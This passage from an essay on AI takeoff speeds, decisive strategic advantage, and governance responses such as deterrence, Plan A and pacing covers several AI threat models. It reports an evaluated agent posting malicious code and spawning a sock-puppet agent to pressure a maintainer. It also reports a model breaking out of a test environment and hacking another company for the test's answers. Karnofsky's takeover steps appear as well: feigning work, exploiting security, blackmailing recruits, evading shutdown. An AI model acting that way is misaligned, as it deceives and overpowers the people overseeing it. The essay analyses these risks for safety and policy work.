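Drexler had made this possibility the centre of his account. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that studies of superintelligence usually imagined a mind pursuing its own goals, an idea that came from idealised models of human decision-makers. He preferred to start with how people make AI systems and what they use them for. Drexler (2019), in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the argument roughly like this:

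1. AI systems come from research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks.
2. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it.
3. Automated research produces better AI, which then makes the research better still.
4. Eventually, this process can supply a service for any task that people want done.

Suppose a city needs software that finds cracks in bridges. One AI service collects photographs, another designs and trains a model, and a third tests the result. The finished product can only inspect bridges. The general ability belongs to the whole development process, which could make a medical scanner or a legal translator next. Drexler called the outcome "comprehensive AI services", and argued that "comprehensive" covers the same range of abilities as "general" does in "artificial general intelligence".

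This version includes recursive improvement, but no system has to rewrite itself. Drexler did not rule out agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals over many steps. In *Reframing superintelligence* (EA Global, 2018), a talk on the same ideas, he described them as useful products of the technology, not its centre. He also called services the short path to superintelligence, so his objection offers little comfort to anyone whose main worry is speed.

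However, one agent may be more efficient than a collection of services. Each time one service hands work to another, some of the relevant background gets lost. An agent that handles the whole project already has that background, and it can use what it learned in one task to do the next one better. Agents also have commercial appeal, because an owner may want to tell an AI to make money and then leave it alone. A set of narrow services cannot carry out that instruction until somebody has decided what each should do. But specialists can be cheaper and easier to check, which is why companies employ accountants and engineers instead of giving everybody every job.

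Many narrow AIs could also act like one system. A coordinating program might divide a goal into tasks, assign each to a different service and combine the results. None of the services would need to understand the plan, just as a company's accountants can do their work without knowing that the company plans to drive a rival out of business. Dividing abilities among many systems therefore makes a takeover less likely only if humans keep control of the coordination.

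### How the two accounts fit 2026

AI has so far arrived much as Christiano described. More than a billion people use it, weaker models came before stronger ones, no system went from irrelevance to dominance, and the leading companies are close in capability. His claim that slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact has less support so far, because world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year.

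Progress may also look more gradual inside AI companies than outside them. METR's study of Anthropic relied partly on models that the company had not released. Davidson had expected something like this, since a company may prefer to use its best AI to speed up its own research rather than sell it. If a company kept its new models private for a year, customers would see all the steps its staff had seen that year as one jump at the next release.

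Drexler's account fits events less neatly. In 2023 he judged that his abstract model matched reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. AI companies do sell services, and AI does a growing share of AI research without any single program rewriting itself. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". But much of the general ability that Drexler expected in the development process turned up inside individual models. Companies now often create a specialist system by giving a general model particular instructions and tools.

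Falling prices could still push AI towards his picture. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. They expect the abilities of today's AI to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. They make an exception for work that needs the very best models, such as a contest between attackers and defenders, and a takeover attempt would be such a contest.

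### Is a million copies one system?

AI companies now build teams of agents from copies of a single model, which makes it hard to say how many systems there are. Each copy has its own instructions and sees different information, so one may write a program while another checks it for mistakes. But all the copies come from the same training, and the same company can usually direct or switch off every one.

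Christiano described a small example in a lecture in November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When the project's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The two agents appeared to be separate participants in the discussion, but they were working on one plan.

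Copies can also work against each other. If each copy's only goal is to finish its own task, they may compete for computing power, and a copy assigned to monitor others may report them. If they all aim for the same outcome in the world, they are much more like one system, because a copy loses nothing when another succeeds.

It also matters whether the copies decide independently. Suppose a secret plan needs the help of 100 copies, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that nobody reports the plan is about 37%. If they all reason alike and make the same choice, it is 99%. Human conspiracies often fail because somebody talks, but conspiracies among copies of one model might be less likely to fail this way.

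For the brain-in-a-box scenario, a million copies should therefore count as one system if one owner controls them all or if they would pursue a shared goal without that owner. They should count as many if different people direct them towards different ends and they follow those directions. The number of computers running the model doesn't decide the count, and neither does the number of companies, since systems from rival companies could agree to cooperate.

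### Christiano's warning

Gradual takeoff once sounded like the reassuring alternative, but Christiano is now among the people giving the most urgent warnings. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of takeover, which is that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, but hoped the real risk was lower because governments might intervene.

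In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without serious precautions. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

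In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that superintelligence in 2027 is a real possibility but worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year below 50%. These are one expert's judgements, not the results of a model.

The warning is compatible with Christiano's expectation of gradual progress. Mowshowitz remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the dates, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. In a gradual takeoff, weaker but already useful AI comes first. It can be used for AI research, and Christiano's main short-term worry is that automated research will rapidly improve the next systems. Each advance can still build on the last while the time between them shrinks.

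Unlike the system in the original scenario, the AI in a gradual takeoff also does not have to start from nothing, because people have already given AI systems access to their computers, companies and research. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises the takeover Christiano has in mind. A swarm of agents inside an AI company gains control of it and copies itself to the outside world. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

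Gradual progress should at least produce warnings, such as the GitHub incident, but warnings only help if people can act on them. Christiano thinks the security of leading AI companies is too weak for a safe delay, because a rival could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making it, while its developer waited. He also doubts that companies and governments assess risks well enough to notice in time that things are going wrong. People could lose control gradually, over months, without any dramatic moment, and still reach a point where they could not regain it.

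This is in some tension with what Christiano wrote in 2018, when he imagined human-level AI arriving in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, world output would almost certainly not have doubled over the previous four years. An economic boom soon afterwards would make the takeoff fast by his own test, even if AI had improved in small steps.

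## Does being first bring control? The American atomic monopoly as a test

Christiano expects AI to improve in small steps and still fears a takeover. Whether a single system or its owner would end up in charge depends on how much power a lead brings. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, and it did not take over the world. That monopoly is probably the best real-world test of whether being first with a powerful technology brings control, but it fits some AI scenarios much better than others.

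### Who would hold the advantage?

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to dominate the whole world. Its holder might choose not to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. He uses a separate term, "singleton", for a world in which one decision-making body has the final say on everything that matters globally. That body could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government or an AI.

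The holder could be a misaligned AI system or the people who command an obedient one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries mainly about the people. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technology was in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

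The example shows that a moderate technological lead can let one side win a battle overwhelmingly. But the coalition did not try to take Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Controlling a country takes more than destroying its army, and a decisive strategic advantage would have to be enough to control every country.

A group of people also has reasons to hold back that an AI might not have. Most people would not bet everything they own on a coin toss that could double it, and most governments would not risk their whole territory to gain more. An AI might accept such a gamble. Conspirators must also worry about each other. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power from the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so everyone has some reason to respect the existing rules. A single AI with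 one goal would have no fellow conspirators to worry about.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether people or AI systems are in control. When Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks, he usually assumes that the company's AI systems have already taken over the company. Its managers might believe until quite late that they were in charge.

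### What six months are worth

Bostrom compared the leading project's head start with the length of the takeoff. Suppose one project starts its takeoff six months before its nearest rival, which then follows the same path at the same speed.

| Length of takeoff | When the leader finishes | Where the rival is on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | Month 4 | Two months away from starting |
| One year, with the crossover after nine months | Month 12 | Halfway through, three months short of the crossover |
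| Three years, at a steady pace | Month 36 | Thirty months in, with six to go |

The one-year case is Bostrom's own example. The two projects' takeoffs overlap, but most of the growth comes after the crossover, the point at which the AI's own work starts to drive most of its improvement. Bostrom therefore thought the leader would still have a decisive strategic advantage.

The same could happen in a three-year takeoff if the crossover came only three months before the end. The rival would again be three months short of the crossover when the leader finished. The length of the whole takeoff therefore matters less than the length of its fastest part.

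In all three cases, the rival reaches superintelligence six months after the leader. The cases differ in how strongly the rival can resist during that time. The leader also has to use those months, for example to disable the rival's project. If it spends them running safety tests, its advantage may expire.

Leads of this size are common. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the Cold War and found gaps between the superpowers ranging from roughly one month, for human spaceflight, to five years, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. Copying usually helps the country that is behind, but perhaps only up to a point. Bostrom compares that country to a cyclist who loses the shelter of the riders ahead after falling too far back. A project far enough behind may not be able to use the leader's ideas even if it steals them.

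### Kokotajlo's argument for one winner in a gradual takeoff

Christiano doubted that a small group could get far enough ahead, because it would still do less research than everyone else combined. In a passage for Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This would make its budget worth $10 trillion, still a modest fraction of world output. AI budgets have grown a great deal since then, and a company that spent $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same figure.

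In 2019 Kokotajlo answered that a project does not need to out-research the world to get ahead of it. Every project can use published ideas. A project that keeps its own discoveries secret has those as well, so it can know more than any of its rivals even if it produces a small share of the world's research. His full argument went roughly like this:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of all others in technology could have conquered the world.
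2. A gradual AI takeoff would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast.
3. Thirty years' worth of progress would then take between about four months and three years.
4. Technology projects often have leads of that length, and a leading AI project could keep one for a few years.

Kokotajlo supported the first step with examples such as warships. He thought the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because one iron-hulled steamship could have defeated all the older ships together.

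He later found a serious mistake in the fourth step and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose each project gains 100 new ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone now works ten times as fast, a rival can gain 300 ideas in less than four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. A general speed-up therefore shortens the lead the leader has by as much as it shortens the lead the leader needs.

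However, this reply assumes that everyone speeds up together. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. Similarly, a project with a three-year lead would stay three years ahead, and its lead in ideas would become enormous. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

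The argument depends on how much of the progress happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo still thought that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, though this was a guess he had not backed with a calculation. He also expected research to speed up while spies and departing employees still worked at human speed, which would make it easier to keep secrets for long enough. But he was unsure whether this would outweigh the shrinking lead.

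Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. If a company had far less force than its government, the government might confiscate its computers as soon as the company looked dangerous. Kokotajlo tried to get around this problem by suggesting that a company could take over its government from inside.

### Three hundred million workers

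Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that AI could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than a capable person. His calculation in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* uses the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 calculations a second. The computation used for training could then run the AI for

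10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

Its owner could therefore run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The result depends heavily on the two assumptions. If GPT-4's training run of about 2 × 10^25 calculations had produced a human-level AI that still needed the same computing power per copy, that many calculations would have run only about 6,300 copies for a year. A brain-in-a-box system that took as little computation to train as Byrnes expects would therefore start without a huge workforce of its own, unless it could get into other people's data centres.

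Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, gives a newer estimate for large models in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, given the size of the data centres planned for about 2027. Two million copies at 50 times human speed could do as much thinking as 100 million people. But he adds that the physical world, or other software, may respond too slowly for them to use all that speed.

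Karnofsky describes what such a workforce might do if its members wanted to disempower humanity. They could earn money by trading or inventing things and use it to rent more computers to run more copies. They could look for security holes in the company that owned them, then appear to be working hard for it while they worked for themselves. They would also need a place where no one could switch them off. They might recruit people to rent property and servers for them, using blackmail, deception or honest promises of good treatment later. From there they could develop weapons or build robots with hidden controls.

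None of these steps requires a superhuman idea, but the copies would have to take many of them without being stopped. Numbers alone would not be enough, since the United States has about 340 million people and does not control the world. The copies would have some advantages over a human population, because all of them could be as skilled as the best one and they might all share a goal. But at first, they would all depend on buildings where people could cut off the electricity.

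Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, creating a balance of power. He replies that this wouldn't help if AI systems everywhere cooperated against people. That may be true, but that scenario no longer involves one system far ahead of the rest. If rival companies' AI systems stayed on their owners' side, the leader's copies would face a similar number of opponents, since anyone with a data centre of the same size could run about as many copies of a slightly older model.

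### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage during those four years, or could have gained one.

The American stockpile was tiny at first. According to figures the US government later declassified, it contained 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Specialist teams had to assemble each bomb before use, and for most of the period only a few dozen aircraft could carry one.

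Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had long opposed war, favoured threatening the Soviet Union with attack, and von Neumann favoured attacking it. The idea was that the United States should build its arsenal as fast as it could, then threaten to destroy the industry of any country that tried to make a bomb, and carry out the threat if necessary.

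The government tried a much milder approach, the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international agency attached to the United Nations would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. No great power could have used its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the agreement. Stalin rejected the plan because the United States and its allies could easily outvote the Soviet Union. Soviet diplomats proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first, but it refused.

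The monopoly didn't even keep a country without the bomb from seriously challenging the United States. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin and kept them closed for almost a year. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air rather than force the roads open.

It is uncertain whether an attack would have worked. In the comments on Grace's post, one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

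American officers reached a similar conclusion at the time. In May 1949 a military committee led by Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But the committee did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet government surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into western Europe. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about ten times as many people.

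By that estimate, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage even near the end of its monopoly. It might have had one if it had put far more into making bombs from 1945 onwards, but the country had just fought a long war and was sending its soldiers home. An unprovoked attack on a recent ally would also have horrified much of the public.

The American lead ended partly because of spying. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American project, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb was a close copy of an American one. The bombing of Hiroshima also showed every government that such a weapon was possible. Kokotajlo instead stresses that even with spies inside the American project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb.

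### What carries over to AI

The reasons why the monopoly did not bring control apply differently to the two possible holders of an AI advantage.

| Reason | People who command an obedient AI | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too few weapons | Chips and electricity limit the number of copies, but making a copy is quick | The same, though it might also steal computing power |
| Doubt about whether an attack would work | Still applies, though AI could help them learn more about their rivals | It might understand the situation better, or attack despite its doubts |
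| Moral and political restraint | Still applies, but they would need fewer other people to cooperate | No good reason to expect any |
| Spying | Rivals could steal the model or the method for making it | Its copies might keep its secrets, but its makers might not |

The atomic case is therefore most informative about how people who control an obedient AI might act. A government might be years ahead and still hesitate to use its lead, and its rivals would use the time to catch up. They could also threaten to sabotage the project or go to war over it. But one case of restraint is weak evidence about what other leaders would do, especially as some well-informed people at the time wanted to attack the Soviet Union.

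An atomic bomb cannot help to make more bombs, so the American stockpile grew only as fast as factories could produce the material. An AI could do the research that leads to a better AI, and its owner's lead might then grow by itself. This is the main reason to doubt that the owner would repeat America's four years of restraint, since an owner who waited might become much stronger in the meantime.

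The bomb is also useful only for destroying things or threatening to. An AI might be able to govern a conquered city, find a hidden laboratory and persuade people that resistance is unnecessary, none of which a bomb can do. Bostrom points out that the drawbacks of taking over shrink as the technological lead grows. A country would be much more tempted to take over if it could disarm all the others without killing anyone, or win over their populations by persuasion, than if it had to fight an atomic war.

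The Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires is closer to that kind of takeover. In each case, a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire of millions. They took rulers hostage, brought diseases to which the local population had no immunity, and relied on many local allies who wanted to be rid of their rulers. Some readers of Grace's post thought this much help made the conquest a poor example of a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would probably have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between humans and be in charge when the war ended.

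This reply is right that a small group can win control of a large society by exploiting its divisions, even when it could not win by force alone. But the invaders in this example were also extremely lucky that disease helped them, and their victims had no experience of such invaders. Countries that have been worrying about AI for years should be harder to surprise.

### Byrnes's "free energy"

Byrnes thinks that some AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage unless people stop its development. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* concerns "free energy", the unused opportunities to gain power that Christiano hoped well-behaved AI would take first. These include unsecured chips, profitable businesses that nobody has started, and people whom nobody has yet manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. A more capable system can find more of these opportunities, so Byrnes expects years of weaker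 AI to make little difference once a big enough jump in ability comes.

He also considers an AI that uses its power only for protection. It might break into every data centre in the world, fix the security or destroy the chips, and then delete itself. That could turn out well, but the AI would still have held a decisive strategic advantage, and the outcome would have depended on its having the right goals. He does not think forcing developers to publish their models would solve the problem either, partly because the requirement would be hard to enforce against a small group with a few chips.

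One answer is to build defences in advance. Byrnes is right that security good enough against a weak attacker may fail against a strong one, but some defences don't depend on being cleverer than the attacker. A superintelligence can't break into a computer over the internet if the computer is offline, and a weapon that two people must unlock with physical keys is harder to steal than one that a program controls. The attacker could still try to persuade those two people. Defences like these take years to install, so they help most if takeoff is slow or people start early.

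Physical bottlenecks also limit how quickly an AI could turn opportunities into control. It could take money or hack into chips almost at once, but it would need time to build factories, robots and power stations. A shortage of chips could hold back its growth if, as Greenblatt expects, the first versions are inefficient. These limits would matter less if the AI could persuade people to do the physical work, or if there were already enough robots for it to take over.

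Rivals with slightly weaker AI may be the best protection, because they would already have used much of the free energy and could defend it. Suppose the leader controls a tenth of the world's AI chips and its rivals control the rest. If power were simply the number of chips multiplied by how effectively each side used them, the leader's AI would have to be nine times as effective per chip to equal its rivals combined. Small advances would rarely give it such a lead, but one of Byrnes's jumps easily could.

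The calculation also assumes that the rivals would act together. If nine rivals, each the size of the leader, responded one at a time, a slightly better AI might be enough for the leader to defeat them. The rivals' own AI systems would also have to stay on their side, which Karnofsky doubts.

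## Three responses: restricted release, deterrence and an agreed slowdown

Rivals can stop a leader from taking control only if they have time to respond. The leader could give them time by holding back its best system. Other states could threaten to sabotage any project that got too far ahead, or governments could agree to slow everyone down. Anthropic held back a model in April 2026, so there is some evidence of how restricted release works in practice. Sabotage threats and an agreed slowdown are largely untested.

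### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026 Fortune magazine obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post about a new model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the post described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic was also privately warning senior US officials that the model made large cyberattacks much more likely that year.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not put the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale, and explained why in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security, for 27 years. Anthropic expected other AI systems to gain the same abilities before long,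 possibly under the control of less careful people.

It therefore gave the model to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, with up to $100 million of free use, so they could repair their software first. One partner was Google, a direct competitor in AI.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at these skills separately. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploits, into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The evidence of a jump in finding flaws was weaker. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

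The leading model was seven months ahead of the trend, and its nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was about three months ahead. Both estimates are uncertain, but they imply a gap of roughly four months between the two models. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lead would let the leader complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival could.

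On some tests, there was no gap. On 13 May, five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that a comparable model was already on general sale. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

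Epoch AI thinks these comparisons understated the gap. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests had become too easy to show a difference between the two models. The version Anthropic gave its partners completed an attack on a difficult simulated network in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed every time. In June, Epoch AI still considered Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

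By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough. Anthropic explained that its new safeguards sent questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

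A lead of a few months in one field was therefore valuable for defence, but it did not enable Anthropic to dominate anyone. The US government also showed that it could intervene. In June it effectively restricted the deployment of Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. This fits Christiano's view that a government could rein in a company before the company became too powerful.

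Restricted release would be much less useful in a sudden takeoff. Anthropic's partners needed weeks to find flaws, and repairing them takes longer. If a system went from unimpressive to superintelligent in two weeks, its owner might not finish testing it in that time, let alone organise repairs with 50 other organisations.

Restricting who can buy a system also doesn't stop it from acting on its own. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes how, in 2026, an OpenAI model used previously unknown flaws to break out of a test environment. It then hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the test's answers. The model was still being tested, so restricting who could buy it would have made no difference.

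If the system did obey its owner, the outcome would depend on what the owner wanted. Anthropic restricted access to its model, but it announced the model and shared it with a competitor. An owner who wanted to take over could restrict access just as tightly without telling anyone.

### The threat of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that does not depend on the leader's goodwill. If one state seemed close to using AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. A state that expected this would have little reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual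 assured destruction.

The threat works only if rivals can see what a project is doing and can damage it, and if both sides know which actions would provoke an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore wanted states to spell out how they would escalate, to let others see into their data centres, and to build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on visibility, because a nuclear attack is obvious and retaliation comes afterwards. Under MAIM, a government has to attack before the harm occurs, based on a guess about what somebody else's software will soon be able to do. The government may start a war needlessly if it guesses wrong, but it may act too late if it waits until it is certain.

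The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumed. Spies can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, but neither reveals a new algorithm. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to setting the threshold for an attack by rivals at AI that improves AI. By then, he argued, the process might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. An earlier threshold would leave more time, but it would also prohibit a larger share of ordinary research, so states would be less likely to accept it.

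Still, a threat can deter people without being certain to succeed. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of noticing a bid for dominance in time and an 80% chance of wrecking the project if it attacks. The bid then fails 64% of the time, which would deter most governments, as long as they believed the rival would attack. If takeoff lasts only two weeks and the chance of noticing in time falls to 10%, the bid fails 8% of the time.

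Deterrence is therefore best suited to a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which takeoff lasts about a year and happens in enormous data centres, with spies watching throughout. Even then, sabotage could come too late if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere. Deterrence also relies on threatening governments, which have cities and armies to lose. The threat might persuade them not to build a dangerous system, but a misaligned AI that already existed might have no reason to care what happened to its country.

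### Plan A: a deal between the United States and China

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a plan for governments called Plan A. It is not meant as a forecast. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040.

Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Scott Alexander describes the arrangements in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

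1. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which come from only a few factories.
2. They use sales records and the visibility of large data centres to locate about 98.5% of existing chips.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is doing.

The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. A secret project could run on the remaining 1.5% of chips, but the AI Futures Project calculates that it would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage.

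Research on verifying other agreements gives this some support. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Some checks need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave.

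Under the deal, companies would keep developing AI, but both countries would raise the limit on its abilities together. They would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI was about as good as the best human experts. The world economy would still double about once a year.

The pause is mainly meant to let these expert-level systems do a great deal of safety research before anyone builds a superintelligence. The systems might not be fully trustworthy, so they would run in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them, and people would investigate anything suspicious. Researchers would need good evidence that the systems were honest before relying on them to work out how to align a much more capable system.

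If the deal collapsed, the world would have far more chips than at the start, and a renewed race could be faster. Plan A therefore allows each side to destroy the other's new computing power. It suggests remote switches that the rival controls, or data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. This is a form of MAIM with the targets and conditions agreed in advance, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. But it also requires each government to give its rival the means to destroy some of its most valuable property.

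Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the deal could work without trust, because each country would have to trust the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, much of which does not exist yet. Another critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan covers in detail how to make computing visible but includes no procedure for deciding what to allow. This seems a serious gap, since the two countries would have to make such decisions for more than ten years while their relative power changed.

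Even the plan's authors give only a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it does, but he supports the plan because he considers every alternative worse.

### Slowing the United States first

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four options that the United States could introduce without China's agreement. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a letter asking the government to help develop ways to pace AI.

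| Option | What companies would have to do | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | Auditors inside the companies |
| Divided computing | Use at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors, and readers of the research |
| Older research assistants | Use only AI trained at least nine months earlier to help with AI research | Auditors who can see what the AI is doing |
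| Maximum risk | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a fixed level | Several independent groups of risk assessors |

Divided computing would leave about 5% of a company's computers for making AI more capable. If the company had been using half its computers for this, it would have a tenth as many as before. By Greenblatt's equation for software progress, progress would fall to about 35% of its previous speed if research labour stayed the same. The company would have to publish its safety research, because regulators would struggle to distinguish safety work from other AI research. If it tried to use the computers set aside for safety to improve its products, its competitors would get the results for free.

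The nine-month rule has more effect when progress is faster, which is an unusual advantage. If AI's research ability doubles once a year, the newest model is about 1.7 times as capable as one that is nine months old. If it doubles every three months, the newest model is eight times as capable. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly should therefore find the rule easy to accept.

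The group prefers the risk limit in principle, but its example shows how dangerous it thinks the situation is. It suggests letting each of three companies run an average risk of about 1% a month, which would bring the combined risk to about 40% after 17 months. By comparison, the example assumes a 75% risk of AI takeover if takeoff happens at full speed. These figures are illustrative, and no assessor yet has a reliable way to measure such a risk.

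The American lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone. The group estimates that lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and methods. The US government could slow development for that year and then speed up again. The slowdown would be more useful if the government also improved security, since a stolen model could erase the lead at once.

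All members of the group agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can replace a company's software engineers, and some would start now. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a similar "if-then" rule, which would move computing power and staff away from automated AI research once that research passed a dangerous threshold. Such rules work only if the threshold comes well before the danger, which is plausible if companies automate their research over a year or more. In a very sudden takeoff, the system could pass the threshold and become superintelligent before the auditors finished their report.

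### If a few chips are enough

Most of these measures assume that dangerous AI needs a large amount of computing power, which governments can detect. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes rejects that assumption because he expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. He thinks it would help only slightly for governments to know where the giant data centres are and what runs in them.

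Plan A leaves a small share of chips untracked, and how much this matters depends on how much computing power it takes to train human-level AI. *AI 2040* gives the example of a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little under the plan because the legal projects would have so many more. But Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train human-level AI. Even if each training run needed ten data-centre chips, the secret project could do 10,000 runs at once.

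| Measure | What it relies on | If about ten chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
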